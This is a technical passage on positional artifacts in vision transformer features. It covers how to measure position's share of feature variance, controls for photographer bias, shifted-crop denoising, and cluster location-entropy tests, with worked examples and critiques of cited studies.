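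## Averaging over many images to find the share of variance due to position

Blank and noise images show what a positional pattern looks like, but not how large it is in features from photographs. One way to measure its size is to average the features at each patch location over many real images. Because content varies between images, averaging largely cancels its effects and leaves whatever depends on location. Dividing the variance of these averages across locations by the total variance of the features gives the share of variance due to position, a number between 0 and 1.

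The method requires no labels or assumptions about the pattern's shape, which is useful because not every fixed pattern is a ramp. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026), on a model trained to imitate several others, mentions "holes" along the border of the feature maps of SigLIP2, an image-text model similar to CLIP, and strong artifacts at the borders of SAM's attention windows. A linear probe for position could miss both, but an average over images would show them.

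### Splitting each feature into three parts

Take $M$ images of the same size, so that the model computes features at the same $N$ locations in each. The feature $f_i(x)$ at location $i$ of image $x$ splits into an overall mean, a positional mean and a remainder:

$$f_i(x) = \mu + m_i + r_i(x)$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{x,i} f_i(x), \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_x f_i(x) - \mu, \qquad r_i(x) = f_i(x) - \mu - m_i$$

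The positional mean $m_i$ depends only on location, and the remainder contains everything that changes from image to image. This split has a unique solution, unlike the earlier one into content, position and interaction, because it attributes the entire average at each location to position.

At any one location the remainders average to zero, since $m_i$ already contains their average. The positional means and the remainders are therefore uncorrelated:

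$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{x,i} m_i\cdot r_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_x r_i(x)\Big) = 0$$

With no cross term, the total variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{x,i}\|f_i(x)-\mu\|^2}_{V_{\text{total}}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|m_i\|^2}_{V_{\text{pos}}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{x,i}\|r_i(x)\|^2}_{V_{\text{rem}}}$$

The share of variance due to position is $S = V_{\text{pos}}/V_{\text{total}}$. Computing it takes one pass over the images and little memory, because it requires only a running sum of the features at each location and a running sum of their squared lengths.

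The positional and image-dependent parts are uncorrelated, but they can lie along the same directions. For example, a channel may contain a positional ramp and also respond to brightness, so deleting that channel would remove both.

The share also depends on the scale of each feature dimension. In the earlier made-up example, 4 of 384 dimensions had 50 times the variance of any other. Suppose position accounts for 90% of the variance in those four and 1% in the rest. The share is then 32%, but it falls to 2% if every dimension is standardised first, so any published share should state the scaling. High-norm tokens that appear at different positions in different images also lower the share, because they add variance that position doesn't explain.

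### A worked example

Consider one channel at two locations in three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | Positional mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| Location B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The overall mean is 2. The six values' squared distances from it are 1, 9, 4, 1, 9 and 4, which add up to 28. The positional mean contributes $2^2 = 4$ for each of the six values, or 24 in total. The remainders are −1, 1 and 0 at A and 1, −1 and 0 at B, and their squares add up to 4. So $S = 24/28 \approx 0.86$.

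In this example, A exceeds B by 2, 6 and 4 in the three images, so every image has the same pattern at a different strength. The average strength counts as position, and the variation in strength goes into the remainder, which is therefore not content in the ordinary sense. This variation is the interaction term from earlier, which *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* calls the "entangled residual". The earlier ramp that flips between images would add almost nothing to $S$, because the variance share measures only the fixed part of a pattern.

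### The share that chance produces

With few images, content does not cancel completely. Suppose a model has no positional pattern and its features are independent random values with variance $V$. The average of $M$ such values has a variance of $V/M$, so the positional means are not exactly zero and the share comes out at about $1/M$. The exact expected value is

$$c = \frac{N-1}{MN-1}$$

For the two locations and three images above, $c = 1/5$. For a grid of 196 patches, $c$ is about $1/M$, which is 10% with ten images, 1% with a hundred and 0.02% with 5,000. So a share of 8% from a dozen images would not be evidence of a pattern.

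The correction rescales the share so that chance gives 0 and a perfect pattern still gives 1:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

In the example, this correction lowers the share from 0.86 to $(0.86-0.20)/0.80 \approx 0.82$. A corrected share can be slightly negative, which means the data show no pattern.

Real feature maps differ from independent random values in two ways. Whole images differ from one another, which adds to the total variance but not to the variance between positional means, so the true chance level is somewhat below $c$. Neighbouring patches also resemble each other, which makes the share less predictable because a few large objects in the same corner can skew the whole average map.

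A shuffle accounts for both by shifting each image's feature map a random distance, with patches that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, and recomputing the share. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of shares to expect when no pattern is aligned across images.

Another remedy is to split the images into two halves, compute positional means $m_i^{(1)}$ and $m_i^{(2)}$ separately, and replace $V_{\text{pos}}$ with $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i^{(1)}\cdot m_i^{(2)}$. The chance errors of the two halves are independent, so their products average to zero. This is close to correlating the feature maps of different images, which is a separate test.

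### From language models to vision transformers

The decomposition comes from work on text. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied it to language models such as GPT-2 and BERT, where a location is a place in a sequence of words instead of a patch. They used four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

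Here $h_{c,t}$ is the vector at position $t$ of text $c$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average of these vectors over all positions in that text, minus the overall mean. As the paper notes, this has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing variation between two factors.

In most of the models, the positional means formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, in a space of about ten dimensions. In GPT-2 they were nearly at right angles to the text averages, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.05. The mathematics guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated, so the near-right angles are a property of the model. A similar curve appeared when Song and Zhong fed random tokens to BLOOM, another language model, so the curve does not depend on the words that tend to appear at the beginnings and ends of real texts.

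*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to images and merges the last two terms into one "content residual", which gives the three-part split above. Position's share of the variance depends on whether differences between whole images are included in the total. If position accounts for 10 units of variance, differences between whole images for 50, and everything else for 40, position's share is 10%. Subtracting each image's own mean first removes the 50 units and raises the share to 20%. The second figure is more relevant to software that segments one image at a time, because differences between whole images have no effect there.

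### The shape of the positional means

Doshi and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through two Base-size models, a supervised ViT with 16-pixel patches and DINOv2 with 14-pixel patches and registers. They computed the positional means at all 12 layers. With so many images, the share of variance that position would explain by chance is negligible.

To see the shape of the means, they applied PCA to the $m_i$ alone, which gives one point per location, and plotted the first three components. They coloured each point by its place in the image and viewed the plot from five angles. In DINOv2 the points formed a nearly flat sheet at every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the supervised model the sheet collapsed towards a line by layer 5.

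A flat sheet has a simple interpretation. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of location $i$, then points on a flat, evenly spaced sheet satisfy

$$m_i \approx u_i\,a + v_i\,b$$

for two fixed vectors $a$ and $b$. The positional pattern is then the sum of a left-to-right ramp and a top-to-bottom ramp, which fits the ramp channels that Pawlowsky and colleagues found. If the points lie on a line, each location has only one number, so the model's average features cannot distinguish all rows and all columns.

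Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, reached a similar result for the Base DINOv2 with registers. They averaged the features at each location over a million ImageNet images. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a patch's exact location and examined its weight vectors, one per location. Both methods gave similar results, with the positional vectors spread over many dimensions in the early layers and compressed to about two in the last ones.

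This need not conflict with the sheet that Doshi and colleagues saw at every layer. They plotted only three components, so their plots would not have shown any further dimensions in the early layers. Both groups used DINOv2 with registers, in which the stray-patch artifacts are weaker. The average map of the original DINOv2 could contain a lattice as well as ramps.

The compression to two dimensions also explains an apparent loss of positional information. Fel and colleagues could decode a patch's exact location up to about layer 8, after which accuracy fell sharply, and Doshi and colleagues measured roughly 20% accuracy in the deepest layers of both their models. Yet Pawlowsky and colleagues found that a linear regression on all of DINOv2's channels predicts the coordinates about equally well at every layer. When the positional pattern is two smooth ramps, neighbouring patches have nearly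 the same positional mean, so a classifier choosing among 256 positions will often pick a neighbour and be marked wrong. A regression that is off by one patch has only a small error.

As a check on their method, Doshi and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the remainders, and it did no better than guessing. It had to fail because the average remainder is zero at every location, and a linear classifier tested on its training data, as this one was, can beat guessing only if the averages differ. The result confirms the arithmetic, but the remainders can still contain positional information, such as a ramp that changes direction between images.

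### Why the papers do not give the size

None of these three papers reports the share of variance due to position in a vision transformer, so they don't compare models on it under one protocol. PCA plots of the positional means don't show the remaining variance, so a perfectly flat sheet in such a plot could account for 1% of the total variance or 50%. Several other published numbers look like variance shares but measure different things.

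Doshi and colleagues split the product of queries and keys in attention into independent modes, each with a query direction, a key direction and a weight $\sigma$. They define a mode's energy as the square of (query component × $\sigma$ × key component) and calculate how much of it comes from content, position and the overall mean. Interactions that involve content dominate in both DINOv2 and the supervised model, and interactions between content and position have more energy in DINOv2.

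Position can account for a larger share of the energy in an attention head than of the variance in the features. Suppose the features have a variance of 1 along a positional direction and 9 along a content direction, so that position accounts for 10% of the variance. If an attention head weights the positional direction ten times as heavily as the content direction, the energies are $10^2 \times 1 \times 1 = 100$ for position and $1^2 \times 9 \times 9 = 81$ for content, so position accounts for 55% of the energy.

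For language models, Song and Zhong report a "relative norm", which is the size of the positional means along their strongest direction divided by the size of the centred features along theirs. Averaged over layers on one collection of web text, it was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2, a model with RoPE. Because the relative norm compares only the strongest directions, it can differ greatly from the share of variance due to position. If position has a variance of 4 along one direction, and content has a variance of 1 along each of 100 others, the relative norm is 1 but the variance share is 4/104, or about 4%. The relative norm also changes with depth. In GPT-2 it fell from 1.00 at the input to 0.08 at the output on the same texts, so the average over layers is a poor estimate of its value for the final features.

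A third measure comes closer to a common protocol. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared four models with learned position vectors, four with RoPE and one with both. For every pair of patches in an image, they computed the cosine similarity of the patches' vectors, and then the rank correlation between similarity and closeness on the grid. In the supervised ViT, this correlation reached 93% of its peak by the input to the third layer, while the RoPE models reached 68–100% of theirs two layers later. However, the correlation does not depend on the size of the positional part relative to content. Because they computed it within each image before averaging, a ramp across the grid that flips between images would also score highly.

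One hint about the share of variance due to position comes from Fel and colleagues, who applied PCA to single photographs and found that position corresponded roughly to the third to fifth components. If position lies mostly along two of these components, it accounts for no more than half of the variance in patch features within a typical ImageNet photograph, because the first two components explain at least as much.

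The second hint is less reliable. Doshi and colleagues correlated the vectors of early and late layers, then did the same with only the remainders. In DINOv2 the correlation dropped markedly, which they attribute to a positional code that persists through the network. In the supervised model it hardly changed. But the remainders also lack the overall mean, and removing a large mean vector shared by all patches could produce the same drop. Subtracting the overall mean first and the positional means afterwards would separate the two effects.

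### Photographer bias

Because of photographer bias, content does not cancel completely, even with a million images, and this is the main objection to averaging. In terms of the earlier split, the positional mean is

$$m_i = g_i + \bar c_i + \bar h_i$$

where $g_i$ is the fixed pattern, $\bar c_i$ the average content at location $i$ and $\bar h_i$ the average interaction, each relative to its own average over the grid. Averaging isolates the fixed pattern only if $\bar c_i$ and $\bar h_i$ are close to zero.

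Position can account for part of a channel's variance even in a model with no positional pattern. For example, a channel might equal 1 on sky and 0 elsewhere, in a photo collection where sky fills 50% of the patches in the upper half of the photos' area and 10% of those in the lower half, evenly within each half. The channel then averages 0.5 at upper positions and 0.1 at lower ones, and its overall mean is 0.3, so $V_{\text{pos}} = 0.2^2 = 0.04$. The total variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so position's share is 19%, although the channel responds only to content. Averaging over more images would make this figure more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

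Both studies of vision transformers averaged over ImageNet, where objects tend to be near the centre, and neither repeated the averaging on images without that layout. This could have affected the collapse in the supervised model. A network that learns to classify objects may separate object from background more than anything else. If so, its average features would differ mainly between the centre and the edges, which would arrange the locations along a line. Averaging over images with no central object would test this.

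Fel and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity elsewhere in their work. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary of 32,000. Some entries were active only in certain parts of the image, such as the left side or the bottom. The researchers suggest leftover position encoding, biases in the training data or local geometry as possible reasons. Three entries were active across the entire dataset, at relatively low strength, and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Photographer bias is a less natural explanation for those three, since left and right differ little in most photographs.

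### Controls: uniform images

The most direct control is to average over images that look the same everywhere. Pawlowsky and colleagues used micrographs for their coordinate probes to avoid sunsets, sky and field-of-view effects. They picked six of the most uniform categories from a collection of 22,000 electron micrographs, including powders, fibres and porous sponges, and drew about 16 images from each. This set is equally suitable for computing positional means, though with 100 images the chance level is 1% and needs subtracting. Many electron microscopes print a bar with the scale and settings along the bottom of the image, which must be cropped out first.

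The same group also used 100 photographs of everyday textures, which are closer to the models' training images. Some of these photographs contain gradients, but rotating each one by a random multiple of 90 degrees would average out the gradients over a large set.

A share measured on uniform images, such as micrographs, does not apply to photographs, whose content varies more. If the positional variance $V_{\text{pos}}$ is 5 in both, but content contributes 95 in photographs and 15 in micrographs, the shares are 5% and 25%. $V_{\text{pos}}$ is therefore better for comparing image types, and a published share should come with a description of the images.

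The *AutoRASOR* maps described earlier are averages of similarities between patches, not of the features themselves. A pattern that reverses from image to image would still appear in these maps, so they are weaker evidence of a fixed pattern than a map of positional means would be.

### Controls: mirror images

Mirroring works with ordinary photographs. Adding the left-right mirror image of every photograph to the set before averaging makes the set's content symmetric, because whatever tended to be on the left is now equally often on the right. Any left-right asymmetry that remains in the positional means must come from the model.

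In the worked example, suppose A is on the left and B on the right. If content caused the difference, the mirror images would give 1, −1 and 0 at A and 3, 5 and 4 at B. A and B would then both average 2 over the original and mirror images together, and the share would drop to 0. If the model caused the difference, A would again be higher than B in the mirror images, and the share would stay about the same.

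To put a number on the asymmetry, let $i'$ be the mirror location of $i$ and split each positional mean into an odd and an even part:

$$m_i^{\text{odd}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_i - m_{i'}), \qquad m_i^{\text{even}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_i + m_{i'})$$

The squared lengths of the two parts, summed over the grid, add up to the total for $m_i$. Using only the odd part in $V_{\text{pos}}$ gives a share free of left-right bias in the photographs. This share is usually an underestimate because it leaves out vertical ramps, rings and every other pattern that is symmetric about the vertical midline. Turning the photographs upside down extends the test to vertical ramps, but it means showing the model unusual images.

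Adding rotations does not remove patterns that are symmetric about the centre either. Pawlowsky and colleagues report that earlier attempts to remove positional patterns by averaging features over flips and rotations had moderate success but left these symmetric patterns in place.

An asymmetry can come from the model without being a response to location. For example, a channel might be active on the left edge of any object, wherever the object is. In photographs with centred objects, that edge is mostly in the left half of the image, and mirroring doesn't change this because the mirrored object also has a left edge there. The channel's positional means would be asymmetric even though it contains no information about absolute location. Uniform images such as micrographs rule out this explanation because their edges are spread evenly over the grid. An asymmetry that appears in both mirrored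 photographs and micrographs is therefore much stronger evidence of a response to location than either result alone.

### Controls: shuffled patches

Mannes and colleagues removed photographer bias without changing the source of the images. They randomly shuffled the patch vectors before the model added any positional information. A patch of sky was then as likely to end up at the bottom as at the top, while each location kept its own position vector or rotation. When they also removed the position encoding, the correlation between similarity and closeness fell below 0.03 at every layer, so the shuffling eliminates the spatial structure that content produces.

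They did not compute positional means, but the same shuffle would work for those too. With a new random order for each image, the average content $\bar c_i$ is the same at every location apart from chance error, so the remaining differences between positional means come from the model's response to location. Unlike mirroring, shuffling also works for rings and other symmetric patterns.

Shuffling a photograph breaks its objects into fragments, so a model may process it differently from a real scene, especially in the later layers. Yang and colleagues separate positional patterns from image content using random crops of a single photograph, which keep the objects whole.

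## Separating pattern from content with shifted crops

Averaging requires many images and is biased by how people frame them. Cropping a single photograph many times avoids both problems. A dog's ear may be in the middle of one crop and in a corner of the next. The ear's features move across the patch grid with it, while a positional pattern stays in place. Yang and colleagues based their denoising method on this difference.

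*EmerNeRF* (Yang, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project with the same first author, used a moving camera instead of crops. It reconstructed street scenes in 3D from a car's cameras and attached DINOv2 features to points in space. The features of a wall should be the same from every viewpoint, but part of the feature map stayed fixed in the image as the car moved. Adding one learned map, shared by all frames, to account for this part raised the accuracy of labelling points in space from 45.1% to 62.1%. With DINO, whose feature maps had looked unaffected, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 55.7%. The shared map could also absorb some framing bias, though, because a car's cameras show road at the bottom of nearly every frame.

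### Two fields and a residual

For each photograph, Yang and colleagues take 768 random crops, each between 10% and 50% of the original size, and flip about half of them. They resize every crop to the same input size, so with 14-pixel patches each one fills a 37 × 37 grid. They then model the feature of patch $i$ in a crop as

$$\hat y_i = F(u_i) + G(i) + \Delta_i$$

where $u_i$ is the patch's place in the original photograph and $i$ is its number in the grid.

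The content field $F$ is a small neural network that takes a pair of image coordinates and returns a feature vector. The artifact field $G$ is a table of learned vectors, one for each of the 1,369 patches. Because $F$ depends only on the image coordinates and $G$ only on the patch number, $F$ has to represent whatever moves with the content, while $G$ represents what stays fixed to the patch. Another small network, $h$, takes the patch's raw feature and computes the residual $\Delta_i$, which covers the interaction between content and artifact.

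Each photograph has its own $G$, shared by all its crops, so the fit shows only that a pattern is constant across crops of one image. Showing that the pattern is image-independent would require comparing the artifact fields of unrelated photographs, for example with the correlation $r$ given earlier for blank inputs.

### The loss and the two training phases

Let $y$ be the feature the model actually computes for a patch. The main part of the loss compares it with the reconstruction $\hat y$ in both direction and distance:

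$$L_{\text{distance}} = 1 - \cos(y, \hat y) + \|y - \hat y\|_2$$

Two further terms train the residual:

$$L_{\text{residual}} = \big\|\,(y - F - G) - \Delta\,\big\|_2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \|\Delta\|_1$$

$$L = L_{\text{distance}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{residual}} + 0.02\,L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The residual term trains $h$ to predict what $F$ and $G$ leave unexplained. The sparsity term sums the absolute values in $\Delta$, which favours a small residual that is zero in most channels.

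The residual network receives the raw feature $y$ as input, so without a safeguard it could copy $y$ to its output and leave nothing for $F$ and $G$ to explain. Yang and colleagues prevent this by treating $\Delta$ as a constant in the distance term and $y - F - G$ as a constant in the residual term. The distance term then trains only $F$ and $G$, and the residual term trains only the residual network.

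Training runs for 20,000 steps and takes 100 to 160 seconds per image, including feature computation. In the first half, $F$ and $G$ train without the residual, using only the distance term. In the second half, $G$ is frozen, and $F$ and the residual train together on the full loss. Because $G$ is finished before the residual is introduced, any interaction that is the same on average across crops will tend to end up in $G$. Averaging over images also counts the average interaction as part of the positional pattern.

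### Which patterns the shifts can separate

How well this works depends on the crops, as a one-dimensional case makes clear. Take a single row of patches, and let a crop that starts $s$ patches into the image have the features

$$y_s(i) = F(i+s) + G(i)$$

Moving some pattern $p$ from the artifact field to the content field, so that $F$ becomes $F + p$ and $G$ becomes $G - p$, changes the predicted feature by $p(i+s) - p(i)$. With only two crops, one unshifted and one shifted by $s$, this change is zero whenever $p$ repeats every $s$ patches, so training cannot determine which field such a pattern belongs to.

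Stripes that alternate between 1 and −1 show the problem. The table gives the features of four patches when the stripes are the only thing in the image, first if the stripes are a positional pattern and then if they are content.

| Crop | Stripes in $G$ | Stripes in $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shift 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Shift 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Shift 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |

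Crops at shifts 0 and 2 fit both explanations equally well, but adding a crop at shift 1 distinguishes them. With a one-patch shift, $p$ must satisfy $p(i+1) = p(i)$ everywhere, so only a harmless constant remains ambiguous. Combining larger shifts can give the same result. Shifts of 4 and 7 patches leave only a constant ambiguous if the grid is wide enough, but shifts of 4 and 6 leave any pattern that repeats every 2 patches ambiguous.

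With hundreds of crops at random places and scales, a lattice or a set of stripes is very unlikely to be assigned to the wrong field. Ramps are harder to assign correctly. Moving a ramp of slope $c$ from one field to the other changes every feature in a shifted crop by the same amount, $c \cdot s$. This error would be detectable in exact arithmetic, but in a real model attention gives each patch information about the rest of the crop, so all the features of a crop can shift together when its content changes. These shifts can easily hide a small error of the same form.

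Astronomers face the same difficulty when they try to separate the sky from a detector's uneven sensitivity using only overlapping pictures. Arendt, Fixsen and Moseley, in *Dithering Strategies for Efficient Self-Calibration of Imaging Arrays*, point out that two detector pixels that never record the same point of sky can be compared only through a chain of other pixels, and that the uncertainty grows with the length of the chain. They simulated a detector of 128 × 128 pixels whose sensitivity varied by about 10% over large scales. Ten pictures with offsets of up to 38 pixels recovered these variations better than ten with offsets of up to 17. The part of the variation that the smaller offsets missed appeared as a false gradient in the sky.

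The corresponding error here would be a positional ramp appearing in the content field. On a row of 37 patches, crops one patch apart link the two ends through 36 steps, while crops twelve patches apart link them through three. If each step adds an independent error of the same size, the error in the end-to-end difference is 6 times the single-step error in the first case and about 1.7 times in the second. A replication should therefore include large shifts as well as small ones.

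Flipping the crops also helps with ramps, as mirroring does when averaging over images. Yang and colleagues mention random flips but don't give the direction. If they flip only left to right, as is usual with photographs, the method handles horizontal ramps better than vertical ones, because the left edge of a photograph can appear on either side of a crop but the top edge can appear only at the top. Varying the crop size helps somewhat in both directions, since it changes how steep a content ramp is on the grid.

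This separation assumes that content features move with the crop and otherwise stay the same, which is only roughly true. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies cutting the image into patches as one reason. If a crop moves by 5 pixels and the patches are 14 pixels wide, every patch contains different pixels. Shifting by whole patches avoids this, but the features of a dog's body can still change when the crop cuts off its head.

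### Testing the separation by segmentation

If the artifact field really takes up positional variation, the content field should be better at recognising what a patch shows. Yang and colleagues tested this on VOC2012, a set of photographs with an object label for every pixel. From each training image they computed the average feature of each labelled class and stored it. They then classified every pixel of the validation images by its 20 nearest neighbours among the stored features. The scores are mIoU, for DINOv2:

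| Features | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Raw output | 65.35 |
| Content field trained alone | 67.81 |
| Content field trained with the artifact field | 70.82 |
| Content field trained with the artifact field and the residual | 70.94 |

A content field trained alone still combines hundreds of enlarged crops, which provide finer detail than one pass over the whole photograph and average out random variation. These benefits have nothing to do with position, so the total gain over the raw output overstates the effect of removing a positional pattern. The 3.0-point difference between the second and third rows is much better evidence that $G$ captures something fixed to the grid that interferes with recognition, because both content fields use the crops but only one is trained with an artifact field. The residual adds only 0.1 points.

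That difference may even understate the effect. Trained alone, the content field settles on something like the average of the features seen at each point of the photograph:

$$F_{\text{alone}}(u) \approx F(u) + \text{average of } G(i) \text{ over the patches where } u \text{ landed}$$

This average largely cancels a fine lattice, so the 2.5-point gain in the second row probably comes partly from removing the pattern. It cancels a ramp less well, because points near the top of the photograph usually fall near the top of the grid.

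*C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* later uses shifted crops to keep a student model from copying the fixed patterns of its teachers. During training, the student and each teacher receive differently shifted crops of the same image, and the loss compares them only where the crops overlap. The shifts are whole multiples of the patch size, to limit interpolation. The report argues that the student cannot reproduce the pattern because it cannot know the exact position of the teacher's patch. This works for holes and stray patches, but the same arithmetic shows that an approximate position is enough to reproduce a ramp. If the teacher's patch is equally likely to be two places to the left or two to the right, the average of the ramp over both positions is its value in the middle. The report shows cleaner feature maps than those of the previous version, but the teachers had also changed, so the maps don't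 isolate the effect of the shifts.

### The trained denoiser

Fitting a separate model to every image is too slow for most uses, so Yang and colleagues add a second stage. They run the crop method on 10,000 VOC photographs and train a denoiser to predict the content field from the raw features. The denoiser is a single transformer layer with its own learned position vectors. On VOC2012, now evaluated with a trained linear classifier, the denoiser raised Base DINOv2's score from 83.60 to 84.84.

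A variant of the denoiser that processes each patch separately lowered the score to 82.15, so a fixed correction to single features is not enough. Leaving out the position vectors made almost no difference (84.81), probably because the raw features already contain enough positional information for the denoiser.

Object detection results suggested that little positional information survives denoising. The denoised features brought no improvement at first, and Yang and colleagues suspected that the denoiser had removed positional information that detectors need to place boxes. After they added fixed sine-cosine position vectors to the denoised features, the detection score for DINOv2 rose to 81.9, compared with 81.4 for the raw features.

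### How much position remains

Pawlowsky and colleagues later measured how much positional information remains after denoising by fitting coordinate probes to the features of the small DINOv2 model with and without the denoiser.

| Images | $R^2$ without denoiser | $R^2$ with denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Micrographs | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Textures | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| White noise | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Position is almost as easy to decode after denoising as before. The denoiser reduced the left-to-right bias but emphasised the vertical one, and this affected practical tasks. When the denoised features were used to segment battery electrodes, the errors depended on height in the image. On nickel alloy micrographs with few labels, the denoised features did slightly worse than the raw ones.

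A small drop in $R^2$ can correspond to a much larger proportional loss in the pattern's strength. In the simplest case, a single ramp with independent noise, $R^2$ is the ramp's share of the variance. A fall from 0.86 to 0.80 then means that the ratio of ramp variance to noise variance fell from about 6.1 to 4, or by roughly a third. If the denoiser also reduced the noise, the ramp's variance fell by more than that. Yang and colleagues also found that the content field depends less on patch coordinates than the raw features do, but they did not find that the dependence was gone.

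A gradient in a denoised feature map may therefore still be positional, especially if it is vertical. Pawlowsky and colleagues do not explain the vertical bias. One possibility is that, if the crops are flipped only left to right, the method removes vertical ramps less well and leaves part of the ramp in the content fields used for training. Another is photographer bias in the second stage, where a denoiser trained on photographs can learn what usually appears at each height and then impose it on a micrograph. Probing a micrograph's content field directly, without the trained denoiser, would help to distinguish these explanations. A strong vertical ramp there would suggest that the crops are the cause, while its absence would suggest the denoiser.

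## Clustering patches and checking where each cluster falls

The denoised features gave poor battery segmentations because patches of the same material fell into different classes at different heights. Clustering can reveal this kind of failure without labels. If position affects the features strongly enough, some clusters will come mainly from one part of the grid, whatever the images show. Clustering can detect lattices and edge effects that a linear regression would miss, but small clusters and ordinary photographs can cause false positives.

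### Location entropy

1. Run many images of the same size through the model, pool all their patch features and note each patch's grid cell.
2. Divide the pool into $K$ clusters with k-means, so that all images share the same clusters.
3. For each cluster $k$, compute $p_k(i)$, the fraction of its members that come from cell $i$.
4. Compute the cluster's location entropy, which measures how widely its members spread over the grid:

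$$H_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_k(i)\,\log_2 p_k(i)$$

Empty cells contribute nothing. The result is in bits and ranges from 0 to $\log_2 N$. The number $2^{H_k}$ is the cluster's effective number of cells. On a 4 × 4 grid, typical values are:

| Where the members fall | Entropy (bits) | Effective cells |
|---|---|---|
| All in one cell | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly over one full column | 2 | 4 |
| Half in one corner, half evenly over the other 15 cells | 2.95 | 7.7 |
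| Evenly over the top half | 3 | 8 |
| Evenly over the whole grid | 4 | 16 |

Entropy ignores how the cells are arranged, so four scattered cells score 2 bits, the same as a column of four. The method therefore works for patterns of any shape, but only a map of $p_k(i)$ shows the shape. Drawing these maps for the clusters with the lowest entropy is a sensible next step.

On larger grids, a strong positional effect can look small. The maximum for a 37 × 37 grid is 10.4 bits, and a cluster that never appears in the right half of the image still scores 9.4. The number of bits below the maximum is therefore easier to interpret than the percentage.

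### The clusters of DINOv2

Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Franca* while developing an open model similar in design to DINOv2. They grouped DINOv2's features for patches of COCO photographs into 65,000 k-means clusters and computed each cluster's location entropy. Many clusters appeared mainly at fixed locations. Some did so regardless of content, while others combined content with position, such as one cluster for car tyres on the left of the image and another for tyres on the right.

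In the first version of the paper, the clusters came from DINOv2's projection head, a small network that assigns patches to learned categories during training. Some of those clusters were also active only at particular locations, so the result does not depend on k-means. It is also consistent with Fel and colleagues' finding that some dictionary entries are active only in certain parts of the image.

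Venkataramanan and colleagues plot the entropies but do not state their mean, which leaves no single figure to compare with other models. They write in their conclusion that positional bias remains in DINOv3. Their cluster plot does not include that model, but the remark is consistent with Cuttano and colleagues' finding that the false matches are stronger in DINOv3 than in DINOv2.

### Deleting the directions that predict position

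To find out whether position causes the low entropies, Venkataramanan and colleagues delete positional information and cluster again. Their procedure, RASA (removal of absolute spatial attributes), starts by training a small predictor of each patch's row and column:

$$\hat y_i = \sigma(W z_i)$$

$z_i$ is the patch feature, $W$ has one row of weights for each coordinate, and $\sigma$ maps the outputs to between 0 and 1. The next step is to convert the two rows of $W$ into perpendicular unit vectors, $u_r$ and $u_c$, and project them out of the features, as Cuttano and colleagues did with the noise directions.

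The procedure then trains a new predictor on the remaining features and repeats the deletion, eight times in all. One round may not be enough, because the best predictor relies mostly on channels where the ramp is least mixed with content. The same ramp can survive in other channels, where the next predictor finds it. Eight rounds delete 16 directions, about 2% of the 768 in a Base model. (The matrix form of this step in the paper lacks a pair of brackets. Taken literally, it would double the component along $u_c$ instead of deleting it.)

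The location entropy of DINOv2's clusters rose after the deletion. This comparison is more informative than the one in the paper's first version, which compared DINOv2 to Franca with RASA. Those two models also differ in their training data and in how training hides patches, which could also explain the gap between them.

The rise in entropy shows that the clusters depended on directions that a simple predictor can use to estimate position, but those directions may also hold other information. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained the predictors on photographs from Pascal VOC, in which a direction that separates sky from ground also helps predict height. Deleting such a direction would merge some sky and ground clusters and raise their entropy, even in a model with no positional pattern. Fitting the predictors on uniform micrographs and then clustering photographs would avoid this problem.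 Deleting 16 random directions would show how much entropy changes when the deletion is unrelated to position.

RASA had little effect on segmentation when Venkataramanan and colleagues applied it to the Base version of Franca. Scores for labelling patches by their nearest neighbours rose from 76.2 to 76.7 on Pascal VOC and from 35.0 to 35.3 on ADE20K, a set of photographs with 150 labelled classes. Scores with a trained linear classifier stayed at 89.4 on Pascal VOC and 46.0 on ADE20K. A linear classifier can learn to ignore positional directions if it has enough labels, so its scores could stay the same even if the clusters changed a lot.

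### Small clusters look positional by chance

A cluster with $m$ members can occupy at most $m$ cells, so its entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 m$ bits. On the 4 × 4 grid, four patches placed at random have an average entropy of 1.8 bits, even though they have no preferred location. This is lower than the entropy of a large cluster spread evenly over a single column, which is 2 bits.

This limit can matter even for large collections. COCO has 5,000 validation images and 118,000 training images. With 37 × 37 patches per image and 65,000 clusters, the validation images would supply about 105 patches per cluster, so an average-sized cluster could have an entropy of at most 6.7 bits out of a possible 10.4. The training images would supply about 2,500 patches per cluster, and random placement would give about 10.0 bits. An entropy of 6.5 bits would therefore be strong evidence of localisation with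 the training images but unremarkable with the validation images.

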